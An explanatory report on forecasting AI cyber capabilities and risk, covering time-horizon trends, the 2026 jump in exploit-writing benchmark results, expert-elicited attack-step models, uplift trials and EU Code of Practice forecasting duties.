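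A doubling time of 3.6 months means about tenfold growth in a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, described a similar pace and predicted it would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of the computing budget and could no longer grow so quickly. By November 2026, METR's estimate showed no sign of a slowdown.

The fast trend comes from tasks with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and its staff judged none of the results good enough. Faisal also cites Ramez Naam's analysis of internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published. Naam found that 80% horizons on employees' real tasks were 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and that extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 to 41 times as long. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at the current pace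 a forecaster with the right doubling time could still be 18 months too early about work of this kind.

### Whether the public record can support dated forecasts

Costa questions whether anyone outside the companies has good enough data for such forecasts. Costa set out to forecast capability milestones but concluded that the public record could not support the planned analysis without strong extra assumptions. Of the 62 systems in the audit, only seven had both an estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon, and all seven were closed models. The figures are not missing at random, because companies choose what to disclose, and they have disclosed less over time.

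The tests also change. Costa compared the results of seven systems on METR's original tasks and on the expanded set. Each doubling on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If that is right, a doubling time of 7 months on the old tasks becomes 5.8 months on the new ones without any change in the models. A forecaster who used old results for early models and new results for later ones would see an acceleration that came partly from the change in tasks. Seven systems are too few to measure the effect precisely, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems tested on both sets.

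Another concern is that most of the evidence comes from one organisation. METR produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73%). If its tasks favour AI, all 52 results share that bias, and their number makes the trend look better supported than it is. AISI found a similar doubling time using different tasks, which is some reassurance, but both organisations tested many of the same models and relied partly on experts' guesses about how long the tasks take humans.

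The backtests partly answer the audit. Forecasting next year's score on a particular test doesn't require knowing how much computation each model used, and past scores on an imperfect test can still predict later ones. The errors of 8 to 10 points in Pimpale and colleagues' backtest, and the 6-point error on SWE-bench Verified eleven months ahead, show that such forecasts can work. Costa accepts that a forecasting model based on release dates may be useful even when computation is unknown, but objects to treating a narrow error band around the trend as if it also covered changes in the tests, the tools and the computing budget.

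The Cybench forecast supports that objection. Its error was more than twice the typical error in the backtest, and two of the likely causes, better elicitation and longer reasoning, could not have shown up in a backtest on older question-answering tests. For a fault tree, a time trend seems good enough to predict a few months of progress on a stable test. A forecast for a year or more ahead needs a much wider range, based on several doubling times and some chance that the next model fits none of them.

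A developer is better placed than the public to narrow that range. It knows how much computation it used and still has its older models, so it can run them again whenever it changes the tasks, the tools or the token limit. Comparing the older models' results before and after the change would show how much of an apparent acceleration came from the new setup.

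## The jump in exploit-writing ability in April 2026

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's strongest released model at attacking software. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported on 6 March that it had found 22 vulnerabilities (security flaws) in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. The model was far worse at writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to make software do something its owner has not allowed. It produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. A month later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in most attempts at a similar test.

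### The Firefox tests

In the first test, Opus 4.6 had to write an exploit for each of the flaws Anthropic had already sent to Mozilla. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a more standardised version with 250 trials. Each model received crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, sorted into 50 categories, and made five attempts starting from each category. The model could switch to a more promising flaw, so choosing one was part of the task. An attempt scored 0.5 for partial control of the program and 1 if the model ran its own code. Both tests left out Firefox's sandbox, which limits the damage a flaw can do.

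Anthropic also ran Opus 4.6 on the new test. According to the card's charts, as transcribed in *Firefox 147*, Opus 4.6 produced a full exploit in 0.8% of trials (again two successes), and Mythos Preview did so in 72.4%. Including partial successes, the rates were 15.2% and 84.0%.

Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws, whichever category it started from. When Anthropic removed the crashes caused by those two, the rate of full exploits fell to 4.4%, although the rate including partial successes was still 85.2%. The 72.4% therefore applies to a browser with at least one easy flaw. An analyst could make the presence of such a flaw a separate basic event. If 10% of targets had one, the average success rate would be

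0.10 × 72.4% + 0.90 × 4.4% = 11.2%

Removing the two flaws raised the success rate of a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 4.4% to 12%, counting partial successes. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that this model recognised the two flaws as promising but couldn't exploit them, and explored the other flaws more deeply once those two were removed. An ordinary OR gate can't represent this effect, because adding a route to the gate never makes success less likely.

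### What the earlier rate could have predicted

Going from 0.8% to 72.4% multiplies the odds of success by about 325, which adds 5.8 to the log-odds. The steepness needed to predict this is 5.8 divided by the gain in θ. The two models were released two months apart, which corresponds to a gain of 0.09 units at the yearly rate Ho and colleagues estimate. If Mythos Preview was also 7 months ahead of trend, as Epoch AI later estimated for cyber tests, the gain was nine months of progress, or 0.41 units. This assumes that a month of progress on cyber tests equals a month of general progress, which is only roughly true.

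| Steepness | Forecast after two months of progress | Forecast after nine months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 6.0% |
| 14 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 63 | 72% | almost 100% |

A forecaster who expected ordinary progress would have needed a steepness of 63 to be right, which makes the step almost all-or-nothing. With a steepness of 14, the forecaster would have had to foresee the extra seven months.

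The earlier test was little help in choosing a steepness. Its two successes in 250 trials showed that the step was possible, but they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 3%. The midpoint could have been less than eight months away if the steepness was 14, or more than four years away if it was 2.

The Firefox curve may also be unusually steep because the result depends heavily on two flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws in many kinds of software. Within a two-hour limit, Opus 4.6 exploited 15 of them in the intended way and Mythos Preview exploited 157. The odds of success rose by a factor of about 12, which implies a steepness of only about 6 for the same gain in θ. Models reach the midpoints of the curves for different flaws at different times, so the average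 over many flaws rises more gradually than the curve for any one of them.

Partial successes would have given some warning. The table combines results from the card for Mythos Preview with those from Anthropic's 2026 *System Cards* for Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Opus 5. The figures for Mythos Preview differ slightly from those above because Anthropic later reran it.

| Model | At least partial success | Full exploit | Full exploits as a share of all successes |
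|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 0.8% | 5% |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.2% | 1.2% | 3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 8.8% | 13% |
| Opus 5 | 87.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Mythos Preview | 86.8% | 70.8% | 82% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.0% | 88.4% | 98% |

The last column splits the task into two steps, gaining partial control and then turning it into a full exploit. The second was harder. Opus 4.8 gained partial control in most trials but rarely turned it into a full exploit. Before April, the only evidence on the second step was that Opus 4.6 had completed it in 2 of 38 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 18%. Extending the trend in partial successes would have shown that models were getting closer to full exploits, but not when they would start producing them.

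In March, Ben Asher and colleagues predicted that the gap between models' ability to find flaws and their ability to exploit them was unlikely to last long, and the prediction came true within a month. But Anthropic had been using an early version of Mythos Preview internally since 24 February, so the prediction may reflect what the company already knew about its next model. This makes it weak evidence that outsiders could have foreseen the jump.

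### Too few hard tests

Few tests were hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely. For n independent questions with the same midpoint and steepness, the standard error of θ is roughly

1 / (a × √(n × p × (1 − p)))

With 100 questions and a steepness of 5, the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.04 units at a success rate of 50% and 0.20 units at 99%. A perfect score gives only a lower limit on ability. Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, it scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%, so its odds of success were only 2.4 times as high. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) suggests that CyberGym was essentially saturated too. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that when Anthropic released the model, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough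 to measure it.

Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's capability index were also too easy for Mythos Preview. The index adapts the method of Ho and colleagues to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To check for acceleration, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its best models' scores over time and divided the slope of the later line by that of the earlier one. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models marked the break between the lines. The later line is fitted to very few models, and Anthropic warns that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could change the result.

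Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to advances that human researchers made without much help from AI, but it keeps the details secret. If this attribution is right, the jump came from a new method introduced between model generations.

Epoch AI built a separate index from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from two hard tests that researchers had released by then, ExploitGym and ExploitBench.

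The interval is wide enough to matter in a fault tree. Under the same rough conversion to θ, being 3 months ahead would double the odds of success at a step with a steepness of 5, and being 13 months ahead would multiply them by 20.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI found much weaker evidence of a jump in models' ability to find flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the number may have risen simply because the organisations searched harder. There was no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code that could show whether the models had become much better at it.

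Partners had mixed experiences with Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated it on par with elite security researchers. In curl, a heavily checked code library that other AI tools had already scanned, it found one minor flaw and reported four that were not real. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more flaws than earlier tools had. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

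Opus 5, released in July, shows the same separation between the two skills. Anthropic did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks. In a test on open-source software, it found a flaw that at least crashed the program on 79.4% of targets, compared with 80.0% for Mythos 5, but it wrote complete exploits for only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. The two models performed about equally on Anthropic's tests of AI research. A single θ would therefore have given a misleading forecast for exploit writing.

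Suppose an attacker must find a flaw, exploit it and get past the remaining defences, and the first and last steps have invented success probabilities of 60% and 2%. If the success rate for exploit writing rises from 0.8% to 72.4%, the probability of the whole attack rises from about 0.01% to 0.87%. A forecaster who assumed that flaw finding had also jumped would have added an increase that may not have happened. Mythos 5's exploit-writing rate of 88.4% raises the total only to 1.1%, and even perfect exploit writing would raise it only to 1.2%. In this example, the hardest step is now getting past the remaining defences, which the Firefox test did not include.

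### Different versions and defended targets

Some early reports found Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI explains that these comparisons often used an early checkpoint, a copy saved before training was complete. That checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. If the early checkpoint was 3 months ahead of trend instead of 7, the difference is about 0.18 units of θ. With a steepness of 14, that would lower a success rate from 72% to 17%.

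Outside testers saw a similar difference. An early snapshot failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI later reported that the April version completed such an attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no other model had completed one. A developer that tests an early checkpoint therefore still has to forecast the effect of the remaining training and repeat the tests when training ends.

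The simulated company networks that Mythos Preview attacked successfully had no active defenders and little monitoring. In AISI's June tests, early checkpoints of Mythos 5 completed the attack on one such network in 6 of 10 attempts, the same number as Mythos Preview. AISI then tested models on a similar network with antivirus software and other basic protections. None completed the attack, though the most successful attempts reached step 21 of 23.

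ExploitBench is harder than the Firefox test because it leaves the standard defences of Chrome's JavaScript engine on. Mythos Preview ran its own code using 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model did so with the standard setup. In a real browser, this would give an attacker control of about one tab. Turning off defences therefore doesn't explain the whole jump, but an attack on a protected computer would still require further steps.

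### A break in the trend or an overstated one

Anthropic describes the jump as a step change in ability. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's release had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI answers the benchmark point by explaining that the comparisons used an early checkpoint or saturated tests. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about exploit-writing ability, since an attack also depends on defences and on people willing to carry it out.

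There are better reasons to think the headline figures overstate the jump. Two easy flaws account for most of the Firefox result, and the low end of Epoch AI's interval for Mythos Preview overlaps with its interval for GPT-5.5. On a test of simulated theft from smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency), Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the amount had been doubling every 0.7 months in recent models, so that lead is worth less than 0.7 months of progress at that rate. Still, a tenfold increase in successes on ExploitGym, spread over several kinds of software, is hard to explain as a quirk of one test. Exploit-writing ability almost certainly did jump, but the size of the jump depends on the targets.

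The next forecast also depends on whether the jump was a one-off gain or the start of faster progress. If it was a one-off gain, θ would rise by 0.55 over the following year, which is the old rate. If the slope rose by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, θ would rise by 1.0 to 2.4, equal to 22 to 52 months of progress at the old rate.

The first evidence came in June, when Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on Anthropic's index, compared with 158.9 for Mythos Preview. Both models were about equally far above the old trend, and Anthropic concluded that the old rate of progress had continued from a higher starting point. The Firefox results fit this conclusion. If θ grew at the ordinary rate, their rise from 70.8% to 88.4% over two months implies a steepness of about 12, close to the 14 estimated for the original jump. But two months is a short time to detect a change of pace, and the error ranges of the two index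 scores overlap.

Later models added to the gain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model met or exceeded Mythos 5 across the company's cyber tests. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2, the November model, scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks that includes simulated monitoring, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5, from Anthropic's less specialised line, scored 67.6% without its safeguards. That line therefore overtook Mythos 5.1 on this test within seven months of Mythos Preview's appearance.

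## From test scores to the probability of a step toward harm

Mythos 5.2's score of 76.3% on CyScenarioBench is its success rate on a fixed set of simulated attacks. A criminal using the model could do much better or worse on real networks because the test leaves out much of what determines whether an attack succeeds. The developer's safeguards may also block the model's help, and some attackers would have succeeded without AI. In their workshop report, Jackson and colleagues treat benchmarks as evidence that a capability exists, not as a measure of how likely or how damaging its use would be. Evaluators design tests to be repeatable and comparable, but a risk model needs inputs that reflect varied targets and attackers who adapt.

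Researchers can turn a score into the probability of a basic event using records of past attacks, trials in which people attempt a task with and without AI, or expert judgement. Most of the work so far relies on experts because they can at least estimate the probability for a model that nobody has built, while records and trials cover only models that people have already used.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

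The most detailed attempt is a set of nine cyberattack models that Murray and colleagues, many of them at the organisation SaferAI, published in December 2025. Each model specifies an attacker, a target and a method. In the simplest, hobbyists send deceptive emails, and in the most advanced, a leading state steals secrets from another government. The rest include ransomware against small and large companies and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. The researchers favoured attacks that had been common and that they expected AI to make noticeably easier, so the nine models leave out attacks that only AI would make possible and don't add up to the total risk from cyberattacks.

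The models share one formula:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

To estimate the probability of success, Murray and colleagues split each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 objectives, such as getting into a network or moving between its machines. They include a step only if failing at it would end the attack, so they join the steps with an AND gate. Where a step has several routes, they use an OR gate if the attacker can try them all and a "choice" if the attacker can try only one. In the earlier ransom example, with a 20% chance for the email and 10% for the software flaw, an OR gate gives 28%, while a choice gives between 10% and 20%.

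Each probability assumes that the attacker has completed the step before:

P(success | B) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the steps and B is the AI model's benchmark result.

The researchers first estimated a baseline for attackers who get no significant help from AI, using historical data and case studies. One cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. The data are poor because criminals publish little about their failures and victims can report only the attacks they notice. The baseline will also become harder to measure. Jackson and colleagues point out that as attackers use AI in less obvious ways, records of attacks without it will become scarce.

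### How experts converted the test results

Murray and colleagues looked at more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. They ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and defined an AI model's capability as the hardest task it could solve. For Cybench, they ranked tasks by how long the fastest human team took. For BountyBench, they combined four rankings that a language model had produced in different ways. AI models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty, so matching an overall score to a capability level is approximate.

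A typical question was how likely a given attacker would be to complete a given step with an AI model that could solve every task up to a stated one. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true probability lay between those two values. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again.

The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. These experts covered only one of the nine attack models, ransomware against small companies. Even this one model required 50 estimates from each expert per round, for ten factors at five difficulty levels.

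As mentioned earlier, experts disagreed more on harder tasks when estimating quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. For the probabilities of the steps, the spread of answers stayed about the same. That may only be because a probability can't exceed 1, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. A similar spread in percentage points can also hide large relative differences. Experts who answer 1% and 10% are only 9 points apart, but an AND gate passes the tenfold difference on to the final result.

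Some experts' ranges reflected their uncertainty better than others'. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average has reason to give a wide range, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked it. Another gave the same answer at every difficulty level for one factor. In a group of nine, mistakes like these can noticeably change the average.

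For the other eight attack models, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware model, where the researchers could compare its estimates with human ones, its step probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If all three quantities in the formula were 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for a harder task, which makes no sense under the question's assumption that the AI model can do all the easier tasks too. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, since the systems making the estimates are the same kind as the systems being assessed.

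### Results at two levels of capability

Murray and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each answer and combined them using a Monte Carlo simulation, the kind described earlier. They reported results for two levels of capability. The first matched the best scores at the time, 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The second was saturation, where an AI model can solve even the hardest task in both benchmarks.

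Expected damage with the AI of 2025 was above the baseline in seven of the nine attack models, and the largest proportional increase was for hobbyists' deceptive emails. The email result has little support from the tests, because neither benchmark measures the ability to deceive people.

Expected damage fell below the baseline for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But at least part of the fall comes from the method, because the experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average even when the best guess stays the same.

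At benchmark saturation, the estimates rose well above the 2025 level. For large infrastructure, the simulated experts estimated that current AI could not help much with sophisticated exploits, but that a model able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks probably could.

The researchers also measured how much each factor contributed to the increases, using the logarithm of its growth. If AI doubles the number of attempts and quadruples the chance of success, expected damage rises eightfold, and the chance of success accounts for two thirds of the increase. No single factor dominated across the nine models. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts expected that more attempts would attract the police.

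### Using the answers for a future model

The experts also gave answers for capability levels that no AI model had reached, so a forecaster can reuse their answers for the next model. The forecaster enters a probability for each level instead of a measured benchmark result. Suppose the next model has a 50% chance of being at level three, where an attack would succeed 0.5% of the time, a 30% chance of being at level four, where it would succeed 2% of the time, and a 20% chance of being at level five, where it would succeed 8% of the time. The average chance of success is then 2.45%, and about two thirds of it comes from level five.

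The method cannot distinguish between models that have both solved the hardest task. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each solved every Cybench task that Anthropic ran, so a step probability based only on those tasks would be the same for both, even though they differ widely at writing exploits. A step probability based on BountyBench could still differ between two such models until both solve its hardest task too. After that, every new model would get the same estimate, however capable.

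Adding harder tests would require consulting the experts again, because nobody has asked them what success on the new tasks implies. A forecaster could instead fit a sigmoid curve to the five existing answers and extend it, but the values beyond the fifth answer would be the forecaster's own extrapolation. The curve's ceiling, which matters most at high capability, would be a guess.

The answers can also go out of date before the tests do, because the answers assume fixed defences and attackers with unrestricted access to the AI model. Murray and colleagues left out the probability of getting past safeguards because determined attackers could get past the safeguards that existed then, but they suggest multiplying by this probability as safeguards improve.

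### Asking about the steps or about the total

Some people doubt that the steps are worth modelling. In an online exchange with SaferAI, one critic argued that experts would give better estimates if someone described a new AI model to them in detail and asked directly how much damage to expect in a year. The experts could then use everything known about the model, whereas the SaferAI method uses only two benchmark results.

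The critic was mainly concerned that the step models leave out how people react. If an attack becomes very profitable, many more criminals will try it. If losses grow, companies will spend more on defence, and the easiest targets will already have been hit. Experts who estimate the total can allow for these reactions. The critic also argued that easy agreement on narrow questions proves little. If experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they are really disagreeing about the structure of the model, which the organisers chose.

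SaferAI's researchers replied that experts had told them narrow questions were easier to reason about. They cited older studies in which breaking a question into parts improved the estimates, but accepted that those findings might not carry over to AI. They also thought a question about total damage could lead each expert to imagine a different scenario, and that a single total would not show which defences to improve. They conceded that errors in combining the steps might cancel out the benefit of asking narrower questions.

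They also admitted that their models treat the parameters as independent. The conditional probabilities account for the order of the steps, but nothing links, for example, the number of attacks to the profit from each. Suppose there are two equally likely situations, one with 100 successful attacks that each cause $1 million in damage, and another in which high profits lead to 1,000 successful attacks that each cause $10 million. The expected damage is $5.05 billion, but multiplying the average number of attacks by the average damage per attack gives only $3.03 billion. Stronger defences would shift the error in the opposite direction, so it is unclear whether the models overestimate or underestimate the damage overall.

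Statistical methods can link the parameters, but someone has to estimate each link. Jackson and colleagues count ten possible pairs among five parameters and 45 among ten. SaferAI was not convinced that experts could estimate the links well enough to improve the result.

The critic is right that the reactions of attackers and defenders could outweigh any refinement of the steps, but experts may not account for those reactions correctly when they estimate the total directly. Neither side had tested its method against real outcomes. SaferAI said it would like to ask for both kinds of estimate and use the totals to find faults in the step models, but had lacked the time and money. That seems the best use of a direct estimate, because a large gap between it and the step model's result would show that the model lacks something the experts consider important.

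### Updating estimates with a Bayesian network

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes larger models that use a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which ones influence which. Each variable has a probability for each of its possible states, given the states of the variables that point to it. When an analyst enters a new finding, the software recalculates the probabilities of all the connected variables.

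SaferAI's models are simple Bayesian networks too, but they have just enough structure to calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds. The Berkeley group's threshold paper calls for networks that also include defences, so that a risk threshold can be defined as a probability of harm. Company policies now mostly define thresholds by describing capabilities in words.

Expert opinion can enter such a network as if it were a small set of data. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of a step at 20%, and the analyst gives this opinion the weight of 10 observations. If testers then see 12 successes in 30 attempts, the updated estimate is

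(2 + 12) / (10 + 30) = 35%

The threshold paper says fault trees are too static for this kind of monitoring. An analyst can rerun a fault tree with new numbers, though, so the main advantage of a network is that each finding updates the probabilities of all related variables. But a standard network can't show attackers and defenders responding to each other over time, because its arrows can't form loops. The number of probabilities also grows quickly. A variable that depends on five others, each with three states, needs a separate set of probabilities for each of 243 combinations.

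New evidence about an existing AI model improves the estimated link between capability and harm, but it does not by itself show how capable the next model will be. The threshold paper suggests checking the link with a backtest, in which the network is given only the information available before a known incident to see whether it predicts the incident. This would be more convincing than experts' agreement that the diagram looks right. The workshop report warns that records of damage vary so much between sources that such tests will be difficult even for cyberattacks.

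### A forecast of damage from AI-enabled worms

A simpler approach is to name one dangerous ability and ask how much harm would follow if AI provided it. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) did this for worms, malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves. They studied worms that destroy or encrypt data, like WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, which they estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, respectively.

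Both worms used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and appeared within two months of a group leaking them. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the exploit is the hardest part to make. They call the kind required an elite exploit, meaning one that works without user action, gives the attacker extensive remote control, and affects widely used software. Their scenario assumes that AI enables 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop such an exploit in three months of full-time work, and that anyone can download the AI model without safeguards.

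They divide possible attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states, and calculate

P(at least one attack) = 1 − (1 − c₁w₁) × (1 − c₂w₂) × … × (1 − c₅w₅)

where c is the probability that a class is able to launch such a worm and w is the probability that at least one member is willing. This is an OR gate over the classes. It treats everyone in a class as equally capable, which can make the result too low. If ten hackers are willing and each independently has a 25% chance of being able, the chance that at least one can attack is 94%, not 25%. Halstead and Righetti say that, in hindsight, it might have been better to include the number of attackers separately.

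They surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, between July 2025 and January 2026, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Thirteen superforecasters answered in each of two rounds, along with eight experts in the first and four in the second. In the step model, the first major worm added $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage. When asked directly, respondents roughly tripled their median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Their median estimate of total annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

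The survey is a rare case in which researchers used both a step model and direct questions, and the answers were broadly similar in size. This is only mild support for the step model, because many of the same people answered both kinds of question after reading the same briefing, and the direct question about total damage covered all worms in the year, not just the first.

The median expert expected AI to reach the assumed level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. After Mythos Preview, Halstead and Righetti wrote that both dates looked too late. They did not think the condition had been met, because no version without strong safeguards was public. But they found it hard to rule out that such a version would meet it.

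An error in the dates does not affect the estimate of harm given the ability. A forecaster who now thinks there is a 20% chance that such a model will become freely available within a year can multiply the extra damage by 0.2, which gives $0.2 billion to $2 billion. The estimate of harm will still go out of date as defences change. Halstead and Righetti expect the danger to be greatest early, before many users have installed fixes. They think defenders might start to benefit more after about 6 to 12 months, as companies replace old software with versions that AI has checked. Their figures therefore apply to roughly the first year after such a model appears.

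### Trials with people

Trials can replace part of the expert judgement with measurement. They estimate uplift, the increase in a person's chance of success from using AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

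This is better evidence about novices than a test in which an AI model answers biology questions alone, because the participants had to carry out the work. But a trial that finds no significant difference can still miss a real effect. Suppose AI doubles the success rate from 10% to 20% in a trial with 75 people in each group. The trial would have only about a 40% chance of finding a significant difference. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends a stricter check called an equivalence test, which determines whether the data rule out any effect larger than a limit chosen in advance. It also recommends trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety.

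Even a precise result applies only to the level of AI capability tested. If the benefit to novices follows a sigmoid curve, a negligible effect in mid-2025 could become a large one a year or two later. How long the result remains valid depends on why the novices failed. Better AI advice could soon make up for missing knowledge, but it might do less for someone who lacks practice with the equipment. A trial that records where each participant fails can help distinguish these causes, and it gives the analyst data for individual basic events as well as for the whole task.

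### Predicting uplift from earlier trials

Large trials take months, and a newer AI model is often available before they finish. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose predicting the uplift of a new model from its benchmark scores. They define uplift as a ratio:

U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

They would then fit a formula to the results of earlier trials:

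U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Each B is a benchmark score, and each β is the change in uplift that goes with one more point on that benchmark. The proposal uses different benchmarks for different dangers, such as biology exams for biological weapons and exploit-writing tests for cyberattacks. Developers would run new trials as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift passed a set limit.

There are too few trials to fit such a formula reliably. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues lists nine results from public trials, and only five give a ratio. On drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, Anthropic found an uplift of 2.5 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4. In the same trial, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 1.5, but an earlier trial reported in that model's system card had found 2.1. So two trials of similar work can differ by almost as much as two AI models in one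 trial. On reconstructing a virus, the ratios were 1.32 for Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. Uplift rose with each model, but we can't tell from three points whether the next increase will be small or large.

The formula is also linear, so it would miss a threshold beyond the ability range of the models in the earlier trials. And like SaferAI's mapping, it can't distinguish between new models that all have top scores on the benchmarks it uses.

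A fault tree needs probabilities, and uplift ratios are an awkward way to get them. An uplift of 2.5 raises a 10% chance of success to 25%, but it would raise a 60% chance to an impossible 150%. If people never succeed without AI, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning that AI has made something possible, which is reasonable for an alarm, but an analyst can't calculate a probability from an infinite ratio. Several of the published ratios also compare scores for written plans, and a plan that scores twice as high may not be twice as likely to work. It would be better to predict the success rates with and without AI separately, using a sigmoid curve for the rate with AI.

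For ethical reasons, most trials must also use a harmless task in place of the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues would accept a substitute if it predicted performance on similar tasks well enough, for example by explaining more than 25% of the variation. In their appendix, they suggest a minimum correlation of 0.25, which would explain only about 6% of the variation. A substitute that weak could help rank AI models, but it would add a lot of uncertainty to a basic event's probability, and the analyst would have to include that uncertainty in the simulation.

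## How developers and regulators act on uncertain forecasts

A developer has to decide how much security and filtering to build while its forecast is still uncertain. The rules for such decisions come from a European code of practice and the companies' own frameworks, and most of them use capability thresholds instead of probabilities of harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, explains why in a report on cyber risks. Capability is easier to test, while limits on the likelihood or severity of harm address risk directly but are difficult for companies to apply reliably because future risks are hard to estimate.

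### The EU Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers the most advanced models. A company that signs it defines measurable tiers of capability for each major risk, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. The company must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must justify it and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

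This duty concerns models that may not exist yet, so a company can fulfil it before training. The Code requires a company to finish its first framework within four weeks of notifying the European Commission about the model and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, regardless of when training starts. After that, the company has to reassess the framework at least once a year, taking into account how it expects to develop and use models over the next 12 months.

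Companies may also use forecasts made jointly with other companies. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a European Commission taskforce discussed combining companies' estimates into an industry-wide view. Averaging the estimates would reduce the effect of individual companies' mistakes, but not of mistakes they all share, such as extrapolating from the same tests. It could also hide what one company knows about its own next training method.

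Under the Code, a company may continue developing a model only if the risk is acceptable. If it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon be unacceptable, it must act before proceeding. When judging the risk, it must include a safety margin for later gains in capability, tests that failed to draw out the model's best performance, and safeguards that people get around. The margin should also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been, so companies can use backtests to help set it. The Code doesn't specify the margin's size, only that it must suit the risk.

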